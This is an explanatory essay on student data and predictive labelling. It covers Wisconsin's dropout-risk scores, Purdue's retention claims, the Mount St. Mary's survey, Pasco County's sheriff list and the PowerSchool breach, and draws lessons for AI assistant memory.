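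When a school or employer supplies an assistant, a second organisation besides the provider can make decisions about memory, and it has power over the user. In 2025, for example, the owner of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace could switch memory off for everyone in it. The Michigan results suggest that most people would keep whatever setting they were given.

An organisation that provides people with an AI assistant may also be able to read what they write to it. In 2025, Microsoft's compliance tools let authorised staff search employees' Copilot prompts, and OpenAI offered large customers access to conversation records. Both companies also promised business customers not to train their general models on customers' data by default. That promise helps protect an employer's secrets from Microsoft or OpenAI, but it doesn't stop the employer from reading what its employees write.

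The Edmodo order has the same limitation. It requires the school to have "direct control" of pupils' data, which means the school can review the data, stop their further use and have them deleted. This sensibly guards against a company keeping old homework for years. But if the rule applied to a chatbot with memory, it would also let the school read what a pupil had confided. Owen's coach could then be more likely to learn of his remark about sleep, even though the rule protects Owen from the supplier.

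How hard it is to refuse an AI assistant depends on whether the person refuses all of it or only its memory. A pupil who rejects the whole assistant may need another way to do the same work, and an employee who rejects it may fall behind colleagues. Refusing only the memory is easier, because the assistant can still answer questions without it. This makes free consent more realistic for memory than it was for the cameras in Skellefteå. A school could leave memory off until a pupil turns it on, hide that choice from teachers, and keep the stored notes away from anyone who grades or disciplines pupils. A pupil who leaves memory off would still have to explain any special needs again in each conversation.

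Consent is much less convincing if the organisation wants the assistant's memory for its own purposes, such as finding cheats or assessing staff. Whoever asks for permission then also decides what happens to someone who refuses, as with attendance monitoring at the school in Skellefteå. In Europe, the organisation would need a different legal ground and would have to show that the use is necessary and proportionate. It is better placed to carry that burden than a sixteen-year-old.

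### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble gives two main reasons for the ban, which are that such systems are unreliable and that power is unequal at work and in education. Datainspektionen made essentially the second argument in the Swedish school case, and the Act turns it into a general rule.

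The ban depends on the setting as well as the technology. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not cover tracking its customers' emotions. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, so an employer or school cannot rely on them to look for burnout or depression.

Students' own preferences seem consistent with this. *A decade later*, a study presented in April 2026, showed 369 participants videos of learning analytics systems. Their willingness to share data was low overall, and especially low for emotion detection and gaze tracking.

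The ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from the meaning of written text, which is a large gap for assistants. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face, voice or typing rhythm, and the Commission applies the ban only to such inference. A school chatbot would probably break the ban if it detected anxiety in Owen's voice, but probably not if it inferred the same anxiety from his typed message about sleeping four hours. The GDPR's stricter rules on health data might still apply in the second case.

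## Wisconsin's dropout scores: predictions attached to individual students

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to calculate how likely each pupil in the middle grades was to finish high school on time. Schools saw the result as a green, yellow or red label next to the pupil's name. The label was a trait inferred from ordinary records such as absences and test results, not from anything pupils had said about leaving school. DEWS ran long enough for researchers to compare its predictions with what some 215,000 pupils went on to do.

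In 2011, the department asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts, but the governor cut nearly $800 million from school funding over two years, including the grants. The department then turned to software, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, a summary of its April 2023 investigation. In 2022, 94 per cent of White students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 82 per cent of Hispanic and 71 per cent of Black students.

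### How a pupil got a label

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's public description of the inputs, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, state test results in English and maths, the pupil's school, and "a combination of student demographic attributes". *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) gives the full list of more than 40 inputs, which includes race, gender, disability, and whether the pupil qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, a sign of low family income. It also includes facts about other people, such as how many of the pupil's classmates had been suspended. According to The Markup, the department's guide for schools did not mention that race, gender and lunch status were key inputs.

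Every year the department trained a new model for each grade, using the records of older pupils whose graduation results it had. It trained the 2020–21 eighth-grade model on the records of pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. The model gave each current pupil a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 was supposed to mean that 60 per cent of earlier pupils with similar records had graduated on time.

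The software then turned the score into a label, using a threshold of 78.5 and a margin of error:

- Red, or high risk: the score plus the margin is below 78.5.
- Green, or low risk: the score minus the margin is above 78.5.
- Yellow, or moderate risk: everything in between.

The department picked a threshold of 78.5 to get a suitable number of pupils in each group, though schools could set their own. The margin on either side was about three points for nearly everyone, so scores below roughly 75 were red and scores above roughly 82 were green. Each year, about 11 per cent of pupils got a red label and 6 per cent a yellow one.

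### Why most of the warnings were wrong

The Markup found that when DEWS predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. Even a fairly good system can be wrong that often when the outcome it predicts is rare.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 65 will not graduate on time. The system flags 160 students, including 40 of those 65.

| | Will not graduate on time | Will graduate on time | Total |
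|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 815 | 840 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Of the 160 flags, 120 (75 per cent) are false alarms. Yet 97 per cent of the students without a flag do graduate, and the system finds 40 of the 65 who will not. A school that picked 160 students at random would find about ten. False alarms outnumber correct flags because far more students graduate than don't. The system flags only 13 per cent of the 935 future graduates, but that is three times the 40 students it flags correctly.

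Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a system. This one is right for 855 of every 1,000 students. Predicting that every student will graduate would be right for 935, but it would identify nobody who needed help.

Whether 120 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a student is flagged. If the school offers flagged students free tutoring, 120 of them get help they didn't need. If the flag leads teachers to expect less of a student, the school has put 120 students at a disadvantage in order to identify 40 correctly.

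The word "wrong" is also a little unfair to the department. A student with a score of 74 got a red label even though the department calculated that the student would probably graduate. Red meant that the risk was higher than usual, much as a doctor may call a patient high-risk who will most likely stay well. But a teacher who sees "high risk" beside a name could easily think the child is likely to fail.

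Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating on time, though they ranked pupils in roughly the right order. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled green graduated on time, as did 83 per cent of those labelled yellow and just under 70 per cent of those labelled red. If both red and yellow count as warnings, about three quarters of the warnings were wrong, as in the invented example.

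### Two different complaints about race

The Markup reported in *False Alarm*, the main article in its investigation, that false alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black students than for White students, and 18 points more common for Hispanic students than for White students. It also reported that the department had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

A false-alarm rate can mean the share of flags that turn out wrong, or the share of eventual graduates who had been flagged. The 42-point gap fits Perdomo and colleagues' data better if it has the second meaning. They found that White pupils graduated more often than non-White pupils with the same score, so a red label was not especially reliable for White pupils. But many more Black pupils had low scores, so a much larger share of Black graduates had received a red label.

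In the same data, White pupils with an actual 80 per cent chance of graduating had a score of about 35, while non-White pupils with the same chance had a score of about 60. A school that worked up the list from the lowest score would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally. DEWS could therefore give Black pupils too many red labels and still rank them too low for support. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

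The model could still have inferred race if it had been deleted from the inputs. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated that a model using only facts about a pupil's school and district could often predict whether the pupil was White. Language models can also infer traits that nobody has typed in, so leaving a sensitive field out of a user's profile gives limited protection.

### Whether a red label helped anyone graduate

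When an early warning system succeeds, the students it flags get help and graduate, which makes its predictions wrong. Some of Wisconsin's false alarms might have been students who graduated because they got help.

To find out, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just on either side of the line between red and yellow. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 got a red label, and one at 78.6 got a yellow label. Such pupils are otherwise much alike, so if those with red labels graduated more often, the label was probably the reason.

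Among the 1,888 pupils within one point of the line, a red label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. Getting yellow instead of green had an estimated effect of 2 points, with an interval that also included zero.

The Markup, which had seen an early version of the research, reported that DEWS had no effect on graduation for the students it labelled high risk. That is a stronger claim than the September 2023 version supports. That version leaves room for a large benefit, since five points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school with a below-average graduation rate and one near the top. The study does establish that nobody could show a benefit after ten years of scores. It covers only students near the cutoffs,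 so it provides little evidence about those with the very lowest scores, to whom schools may have given the most attention.

Part of the difficulty is that the state never found out what schools did with the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on a score. Sara Croney, a district superintendent, told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" The paper also notes that the state did not systematically collect data on the help that pupils received. If a red label made no difference, the tutoring may have been poor, or there may have been none.

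Trials of similar systems elsewhere were not much more encouraging. In one that Perdomo and colleagues describe, the US Department of Education gave early warning systems to about half of 73 schools. After a year, slightly fewer pupils in those schools were chronically absent, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

### Doing without individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin had needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the state's data on each pupil, plus data on schools and districts, and another on the school and district data alone. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils whose records neither model had seen.

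Each model flagged the 11 per cent of pupils it rated most at risk. Of those flagged using individual data, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those flagged by school and district. The individual data helped only a little, because pupils in the same Wisconsin school tend to have similar chances of graduating. Five schools, out of more than 500, accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

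The researchers argue that the 7-point difference doesn't matter in practice. If tutoring raises every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, tutoring 1,000 pupils produces 50 more graduates, whether their chance was 61 or 68 per cent to begin with. This assumes that tutoring works equally well for both groups. If it works best for the pupils in most trouble, individual scores have an advantage that the calculation leaves out. But it could also work best for pupils who are nearly passing already, which could favour choosing pupils on the basis of their school, since those chosen that way had better attendance and test results.

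But choosing by school overlooks struggling children in successful schools. The individual model gave about 10 per cent of the pupils in the test less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating, and the school-based model did not flag them. Perdomo and colleagues reply that successful schools have fewer pupils in difficulty and more staff time for each. They also warn against applying their result to places with very different populations, such as New York City.

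European law did not apply in Wisconsin, but it would treat this as a question of data minimisation. If the state could direct help nearly as well using facts about schools, it is hard to call a child's race or disciplinary record necessary. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar point when he told García Mathewson that he recommended aggregate data wherever they would serve the purpose. Aggregate data could be enough for sending money to a school, but a tutor, human or software, still needs information about what a particular pupil finds hard.

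### The state's defence and the withdrawal

The department defended DEWS as a way to direct support to students who might need it. The system used the past to predict the future "all in order to change course in the present", according to a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin. A spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis was not racist but was "math that reflects our systems", and that the department needed such tools because the education system itself was racist. Swetz also accused the reporters of a fundamental misunderstanding but did not explain what it was.

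This defence has some merit, because the gap in graduation rates existed before DEWS and an accurate model would have reflected it. But under American civil rights law, a government that takes race into account must meet a stricter standard. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology told García Mathewson that the use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropouts is surely such an interest, but the department could not show that the labels prevented any dropouts.

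On 12 October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the scores from its dashboard. In a letter to district administrators, it said it was pausing them to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. The letter did not mention race or false alarms. In August 2026, the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the system's future. Districts had been able to download all their pupils' scores in one visit, so removing the scores from the dashboard did not delete any copies they already had.

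The department announced in *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026) that the state's graduation rate reached a record in 2024–25. This is not evidence that schools do better without DEWS, because most of the students who graduated in 2025 were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the department was still scoring them.

### Purdue's retention claim

Wisconsin could not show that its labels worked, but Purdue University in Indiana claimed that its software, Course Signals, raised retention (the share of students who stay at the university) by 21 per cent. Course Signals gave students a green, yellow or red signal in each course, based on factors such as attendance, earlier grades and marks so far. Unlike the pupils in Wisconsin, Purdue's students saw their signals.

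Students seemed to benefit only if they took at least two courses that used the software. Hapgood's *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013), a post on education technologist Mike Caulfield's blog, reports that a Purdue press release called two "the magic number". Students who took only one such course stayed enrolled no more often than those who took none.

Caulfield suspected that Purdue had reversed cause and effect. Students who stay longer have more semesters in which to take Signals courses, and a student who leaves at Christmas has had only one. The group with two Signals courses will therefore contain few early leavers, even if the software does nothing. Similarly, people who have had many car accidents live longer on average than people who have had few, because each extra year of life is another chance to have an accident.

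Alfred Essa, who worked on analytics at the publisher McGraw-Hill, tested this with a simulation in which students randomly received chocolates instead of taking Signals courses. The chocolates had no effect on whether students stayed, but e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* reports that students who got two or more still appeared to stay more often, much as in Purdue's results.

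Purdue's Matt Pistilli defended the work as "a straightforward analysis of retention rates", in comments to Inside Higher Ed that downes.ca reproduces. He was open to discussing access for outside researchers but said releasing the data could violate students' privacy. That is a fair concern, but without the data others could not check a result that two large software companies had relied on in designing their own products. According to *NPR and Missed (Course) Signals* (Feldstein, 2014), NPR was still reporting in July 2014 that Course Signals raised students' chance of staying another year from 83 to 97 per cent.

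The critics did not dispute a separate finding that students got better grades in courses that used the software. Caulfield also thought a smaller effect on retention might remain after a proper analysis, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (2013).

A company could easily make Purdue's mistake with assistant memory. People who use an assistant for a year collect more saved memories than people who quit after a week, so users with many memories will look more loyal even if the memories don't help them.

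### Advisers who act on the warnings

The best evidence on whether such warnings can help comes from Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), an experiment that avoided Purdue's error by assigning students at random. It began in 2016 at 11 American public universities, and all the students came from low-income families or were the first in their family to go to university. Half got a dedicated adviser, help with planning their degree, and contact prompted by an early alert system. Most of these advisers looked after 150 students or fewer. The other half got their university's usual advice.

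The extra advice made no overall difference after six years. Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023), in *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, followed 10,037 students and found that 70 per cent of each group had graduated. Including students who were still enrolled, the figures were 76 per cent with the extra advice and 77 per cent without. The University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* had earlier reported positive results at five campuses after three years, significant at three of them, but the improvements did not last at most campuses.

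At Georgia State University, by contrast, 68 per cent of students with the extra advice graduated, compared with 61 per cent of the others. Among Black students the figures were 70 and 55 per cent, while other students gained almost nothing. Georgia State did not use race in its alerts, but its Black students received a relatively large amount of the advice, which may partly explain why they gained most.

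Researchers who test 11 universities separately will probably find a good result somewhere by luck. The study counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.10, so about two of its 22 tests (two outcomes at each of 11 universities) would pass by luck. The report highlights two results, the gain at Georgia State and a 5-point fall in persistence at the University of California, Riverside. However, the Georgia State result also passes a stricter test, and it has a plausible explanation. Georgia State had developed the approach and was the only university to continue it for six years. The others stopped after three, and some never managed to put every part in place.

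Even at Georgia State, the trial tested the whole package, so it cannot show how much the alerts contributed. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) investigated this using records of 5,269 meetings that five advisers held there. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' actions plausibly drew on information the software did not have, such as a student's money troubles, career plans or family circumstances. Their statistical test shows only that this is possible, but the advisers' written notes support it. An adviser who asked Owen about his falling marks might have learned about the four hours of sleep.

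A trial at ten community colleges in North Carolina supports this conclusion. Valentine and Price, in *Improving Student Success Through Proactive Coaching*, found that the benefits of coaching grew as students got to know their coach. Predictions seem to help most when they prompt someone to talk with the student, but Wisconsin provided predictions without funding those conversations.

### What a label does to the pupil and to its readers

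Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, first heard of DEWS from a reporter. Newton, who had three jobs and was earning college credits, told The Markup that calling students "high risk" doesn't motivate them to graduate. Kennise Perry, a former student who had a difficult childhood, thought the system labelled children without giving them a chance.

The students interviewed found the idea of the label insulting, but the interviews do not show how the labels affected students who had them. Students who never saw their label could not point out mistakes in it, and it could discourage or otherwise affect them only through the adults who read it.

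Townsend described how this can happen without software. After a year of uneven grades, Townsend's counsellor would not recommend advanced classes. Townsend took two anyway, encouraged by Newton and by family, and was enjoying them. The counsellor knew Townsend and had seen the grades, but a teacher with only a red label might make the same judgement on much less information.

The comparison at the threshold suggests that red labels did not badly damage pupils' chances of graduating. Pupils just below the line were estimated to graduate more often than those just above it, and the data make it unlikely that the label lowered graduation rates by more than about two percentage points. The labels may still have hurt pupils in ways that graduation rates do not measure, such as by affecting which classes they were offered or how teachers spoke to them.

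It matters who reads the label. Advisers at Georgia State could see a student's risk level, but they could also check in regular meetings whether it made sense. When an assistant stores an inferred trait such as "anxious", only the language model may read it, and the model adjusts its next answer without anyone checking the inference. The user can correct the note only if the company shows it to them.

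People who see a label can also use it for something it does not measure. The Markup found that middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a programme called the "Violence Free Zone", which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A pupil could have had a low score after changing schools twice and doing badly in a maths test.

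## Mount St. Mary's and Pasco County: student data turned against students

Two other American cases are harder to defend than Racine's, where the dropout scores at least stayed within the school system. In 2015, the president of Mount St. Mary's, a small Catholic university in Maryland, wanted some new students to leave within weeks of arriving, and a survey of the whole class was a possible way to choose them. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office combined school records with child welfare records to list children who might become criminals.

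### What the university asked its new students

On 22 August 2015, during orientation, first-year students at Mount St. Mary's took a survey from the office of the president, Simon Newman. The introduction called it a "very valuable tool" for learning about themselves and said there were "no wrong answers". But a July email had told instructors that the survey should help the university choose future students, according to *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate* in the student newspaper, The Mountain Echo.

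The survey began with harmless questions about possible new courses. Jaschik (2016), in *The Questions Developed to Cull Students*, reported that later questions asked whether students had felt depressed in the past week, whether they had a learning disability, and whether they were confident that their families could pay for their education. Students were also asked to respond to the statement "I thought my life had been a failure." The survey asked for their six-digit identification numbers, so the university could connect the answers to names.

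The evening before, the provost, David Rehm, emailed Newman to raise concerns about how the university might use the results. Newman replied that there was time to decide how to report the results to students, and added, "My short term goal is to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th." Josh Hochschild, then a dean, told colleagues that using the survey to identify students for dismissal would be unethical. Leona Sevick, the associate provost, pointed out that the university's rules let it dismiss students who did not attend or who caused a disturbance, but not students it expected to fail. The university went ahead with the survey the next day.

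### How early departures raise a retention rate

The university had to report its enrolment to the federal government as of 25 September and would calculate retention from that number, so students who left before that date would not count as dropouts. Newman expected 20 to 25 early departures to raise retention by 4 to 5 per cent.

An invented class has 500 students, and 100 of them drop out during the year, so retention is 80 per cent. If 25 of those 100 leave before the official count, the class is recorded as having 475 students. The same 400 stay, but retention is now 84 per cent.

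The retention rate can rise even if the university chooses badly. If 19 of the 25 early leavers would otherwise have stayed, the university loses those 19 students but keeps 381 out of 475, or 80.2 per cent, which is a slight improvement. Wisconsin's dropout warnings were wrong three times in four, and predictions that inaccurate would still be enough to raise the rate.

In September, Newman asked Greg Murry, who directed a first-year course, for a list of students its professors thought were unlikely to finish the year. Murry objected that they did not know enough and that they might remove students who would make it. According to Murry, Newman answered that there would be "some collateral damage" and told him to stop thinking of students as cuddly bunnies: "You just have to drown the bunnies…put a Glock to their heads." An economics professor who was present confirmed this account to The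 Mountain Echo. The president's office insisted on moving the deadline to 2 October, but nobody supplied names and the plan failed.

The case is therefore evidence of what a university president wanted to do, not of harm to particular students. It is unclear whether anyone ever tried to pick students by their survey answers, and the university did not reply when Inside Higher Ed asked.

### Newman's defence and resignation

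Newman wrote to staff in December 2015 that it had "never been a goal to 'kick out' first year students" because they were doing badly. According to Higher Ed Dive, he later told The Washington Post that the student newspaper had mischaracterised a plan to serve students better and help them succeed, possibly at a less selective institution. Marketplace (2016) reported that the plan was to invite students at risk of dropping out to leave early with a refund. John Coyne, the university's board chairman, also called the student newspaper's report "grossly inaccurate" and said the aim was to intervene early so that new students had every opportunity to succeed.

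The refund is a reasonable point, since a student certain to drop out in March is better off leaving in September with the money back. But it does not explain why Newman had a target number, or why the students had to go before the federal count. In his own email, Newman gave the retention rate as the reason. Students invited to leave could hardly judge the offer without knowing this.

After the story came out in January 2016, Newman fired two professors, one of them tenured, and demoted Rehm. The faculty demanded Newman's resignation, though a majority of students said they supported him, according to an Associated Press caption in The Daily Campus (2016). FIRE, a campus free-speech group, also notes concerns about the university's accreditation. Newman resigned on 29 February, after apologising and saying that the intention was to help students at risk of failing (The Daily Pennsylvanian,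 *Mount St. Mary president resigns*, 2016).

### How school records reached a sheriff's list

The Pasco Sheriff's Office drew on three sets of records. The school district's Early Warning System tracked grades, attendance and behaviour to find students at risk of failing. A state child welfare database held children's abuse histories, and police across Florida could use it to investigate abuse and find missing children. The office's own files covered arrests, running away, custody disputes and friendships.

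The Pasco Sheriff’s Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018) sets out the scoring. Analysts took the roster of each school, matched every student with the three sets of records, and removed those who were "on track" in everything. The others got a label in each category, and the thresholds were low:

| Record | "At risk" | "Off-track" |
|---|---|---|
| Course grades | One D | One F |
| Absences in a quarter | 3–4 | 5 or more |
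| Discipline referrals in a quarter | 1 | 2 |
| Custody disputes | 2 | 3 or more |
| Victim of a personal crime | – | Once |
| Types of childhood trauma, such as physical abuse | 1–3 | 4–5 |

Analysts then replaced the counts with coloured shading. They also merged the trauma categories into one rating, because most of the details were sensitive or the office could not disclose them. A deputy could learn that something was wrong in a child's home, but not what it was. The manual presents this as an advantage, since the rating might "prompt further discussion and self-disclosure".

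In November 2020, the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the list had 420 children on it, from schools with more than 30,000 students in total. Far more than 420 students must have had a D or missed three days in a quarter, so the office presumably narrowed the list further, but the manual's scoring instructions give no cut-off.

The sheriff's office did not tell the children or their parents that it was using school data to identify possible future criminals. Kurt Browning, the schools superintendent, and the principals of two high schools did not know either. Browning told the Tampa Bay Times that this was no cause for concern. The district's agreement allowed the sheriff to use the data only for police work, and Browning assumed the office was following it.

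### What the sheriff's office said

The office told the Tampa Bay Times that it used the list only to help deputies in schools offer "mentorship" and "resources", and gave fishing trips and clothes for children in need as examples. Only those deputies and one analyst could see it. The office also said the list identified children at risk of self-harm, truancy, drug use or becoming victims of crime. Browning said cooperation with the sheriff had strengthened since the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, also in Florida, and could save lives. A sheriff's spokesperson told Education Week (2020), "We stand by this program".

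The manual supports part of this defence. It directs deputies in schools to match listed children with suitable support and to look for alternatives to arrest when possible. But it describes the children as "destined to a life of crime", and the reporters found no mention in it of self-harm or the other risks. It also gives the same deputies the job of finding "the seeds of criminal activity" and visiting the most at-risk students at home to find more risk factors for offending. So a child who confided in a deputy on a fishing trip was talking to someone whose job included gathering intelligence.

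The office cited a 2015 study that linked repeated childhood trauma to serious offending. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual references, told the reporters that such links were "extremely weak" and that the vast majority of children the method picked out would never get into serious trouble.

Nobody can say how much the list harmed the children on it, because they did not know about it and could not connect it with how deputies treated them. The nearest evidence is from the summer of 2011, when school deputies made hundreds of home visits to at-risk children. The deputies offered support, but also asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken curfew or probation orders.

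### How the investigations and lawsuits ended

The Future of Privacy Forum's lawyers concluded that the arrangement broke both FERPA and the district's contract with the sheriff. Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program* explains that a deputy who works in a school can see student records as a "school official" but may not pass them to the sheriff's office without parental consent, except in cases such as an emergency or a court order.

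The U.S. Department of Education opened an investigation in April 2021 (Future of Privacy Forum, *U.S. Department of Education Opens an Investigation into Pasco County's Predictive Policing*) but does not appear to have published a result. In May, the district and the sheriff agreed to end school deputies' access to grades, attendance, discipline records and the Early Warning System. But the Associated Press (2021) reported that a sheriff's analyst on the schools' threat-assessment team kept access to student data.

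The U.S. Department of Justice also investigated the district. The inquiry began with an allegation about data sharing but "eventually shifted" to the treatment of students with disabilities, a district spokesperson said in Disability Scoop's *Justice Department* (2024). The department's *Pasco County Schools Investigation* (2024), a letter to Browning, concluded that schools had routinely suspended these students or called in police over behaviour that resulted from their disabilities. The district disagreed but signed a settlement. The letter makes no finding about the sheriff's list, but discipline referrals counted towards a child's score, so the list probably reflected some of this discrimination.

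The main lawsuit against the sheriff, Chris Nocco, concerned a separate programme. His office also kept a list of "prolific offenders", based on arrests and suspected offences, and deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on it, some of them teenagers. Of the four people who sued in March 2021, one had been on the list and the others had sons on it. In its *Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found nothing unconstitutional in the written policies but left it to a trial to decide what deputies had done in practice.

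The two sides settled for $105,000 in December 2024, before trial. The Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) states that visits to the plaintiffs' homes went beyond what the law allows an ordinary visitor and interfered with family relationships. In the agreement, the sheriff commits not to bring back a similar programme but denies liability. The plaintiffs' lawyers treated the agreement as an admission that the programme violated the Constitution. In a statement carried by FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, the sheriff's office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe".

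None of these proceedings settled whether the office could lawfully build a list from school and welfare records. A narrower case concerned access to records about the office's policing programme, including its work on "at-risk youths". In May 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled that the office had improperly withheld these records and must pay the legal fees of the civil rights group that had requested them, according to FlaglerLive's *Pasco Sheriff Ordered to Pay Legal Fees After Suppressing Public Records* (2025). The group's lawyers at Southern Legal Counsel say it had requested only data that did not identify anyone.

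### Three ways a purpose changes

An institution can adopt a new goal for data it already holds. The plan at Mount St. Mary's did not require the survey answers to leave the university, so a ban on selling or sharing them would not have prevented it. An AI company that starts using stored conversations to choose advertisements also changes its goal. Newman's goal may not have been new, though. Newman was planning the departures before the students arrived, and Sevick did not know whether dismissals had been part of the survey's original purpose. If they had been, the university had hidden that purpose from the start.

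Data can also move to an institution with a different job. A school tracks absences to get a child back into class, while a sheriff's office may use them to predict whether the child will commit crimes. In Pasco County the transfer was easy to overlook because the same people worked for both institutions. The district paid the sheriff $2.3 million a year for 32 deputies in its schools, who could read a record as school officials and act on it as police. Their contract required them to hold student records "in strict confidence", but this did little to protect students because the superintendent did not know what the sheriff's office did with the records. Pasco may not be unusual. Florida law requires school districts to share student data with local police, according to a letter from the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats.

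Finally, an institution may keep its official goal but measure it in a way that rewards removing people. "Improving retention" can mean tutoring a struggling student or persuading that student to leave before students are counted. Purpose limitation does little to prevent the second because both fit the stated purpose. The sheriff's prolific-offender programme had a similar problem, since a county's crime falls whether offenders reform or move to the next county. Wilson (2024) reports in *Case Closed* that the plaintiffs' lawyers found an email in which a deputy described the aim as making people on the list "move away or go to prison". Another deputy's performance review listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as a major accomplishment.

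### Why collecting less would not have helped

Nearly all the data in these two cases would have passed a data minimisation test. A counsellor needs to know which students are depressed, and a financial aid office needs to know whose family may run out of money. Faculty members at Mount St. Mary's told Jaschik they saw nothing wrong with reaching out to such students, but objected to hiding that the university could use the answers to decide whom to discourage from staying. In Pasco County, teachers needed grades and absences to help students who were failing, and child protection workers needed abuse histories to keep children safe.

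The identification number is the most questionable item on the university's survey. Kevin Kruger, president of an association of student affairs administrators, contrasted it with a national health survey that gives each student a random number. Random numbers might have been enough if the university had only wanted to improve its admissions, the purpose it gave instructors. But it had promised the students advice, and it could not advise individuals without knowing who they were.

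Newman's plan did not depend on the survey. By September, the president's office was asking professors and a university committee for names. Teachers who know their students well enough to help them also know which ones are struggling, and a university cannot remove that knowledge by collecting less data. A school also cannot stop recording grades, even though a single D was enough for an "at risk" label in Pasco County.

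The limits that worked restricted what people could do with information the institution already had. Pasco's schools cut off the deputies' access. At Mount St. Mary's, the rules did not allow the university to dismiss students for being likely to fail, and the professors refused to write the list. Newman needed their cooperation because much of what they knew about their students was not written down. If an AI tutor had kept a detailed memory of each student, Newman's office might have produced the list without asking the professors.

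## PowerSchool and the Los Angeles school chatbot: records that outlast their purpose

Unlike the institutions at Mount St. Mary's and in Pasco County, schools that used PowerSchool, an American supplier of student information systems, kept many records that nobody needed any more. In December 2024, a hacker copied the records of millions of people from these systems, including some who had left school decades earlier.

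Six months earlier, the Los Angeles school district had shut down a chatbot called Ed because AllHere, the company that built it, was in financial trouble. Ed also used pupils' records, and a former AllHere executive said the chatbot shared more of them than it needed to.

### The theft and the ransom

The hacker used a technical support worker's stolen login to get into PowerSchool through a support portal that did not require a second proof of identity.

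Matthew Lane, then a 19-year-old university student in Massachusetts, later pleaded guilty. According to the charging document, *United States of America v. Matthew D. Lane* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), he first used the login on 4 September 2024 and took one customer's data. In December, he rented a server in Ukraine and copied students' and teachers' data to it, including dates of birth, Social Security numbers and medical information. On 28 December, the company received a demand for 30 Bitcoin, then worth about $2.85 million, with a threat to leak the data worldwide.

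PowerSchool paid a ransom, and the hacking group showed the company a video of software deleting the stolen data. In May 2025, somebody nevertheless demanded money from the Toronto and Peel school boards, among others, to keep the same data private. PowerSchool's explanation was that a member of the group had gone rogue, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025).

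A video cannot prove that no other copy exists. Lane had offered a similar assurance to another victim, a telecommunications company, in the spring of 2024. The company asked why it should pay when it had read in an earlier message that several copies of its data were circulating. Lane replied, "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now."

In October 2025, a judge sentenced Lane to four years in prison and ordered restitution of about $14.1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). Lane returned roughly $160,000, but SecurityWeek reported that most of the $3 million was still missing. As of November 2025, the Ontario investigator, Harpreet Bains, knew of no sign that anyone had published or sold the PowerSchool data, but still advised schools to assume that the thieves might use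 it.

### Who counted the victims

The most common figure for the number of people affected by the PowerSchool hack is 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers in 6,505 school districts. It comes from the technology news site BleepingComputer, and SC Media's *Over 70M purportedly compromised in PowerSchool hack* treats it as a claim. The ransom demand gave similar numbers, but extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. PowerSchool's website said at the time that the company connected "60 million+ students", so the hackers may have taken nearly all of those students' records or may have borrowed the company's own number.

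BleepingComputer's figures were right about at least one district. It reported about 1.48 million Toronto students, and the school board confirmed about 1.49 million to Global News (*PowerSchool data breach hit nearly 1.5M past, present Toronto students*). PowerSchool said it did not "intend to downplay" the larger totals, but did not confirm them.

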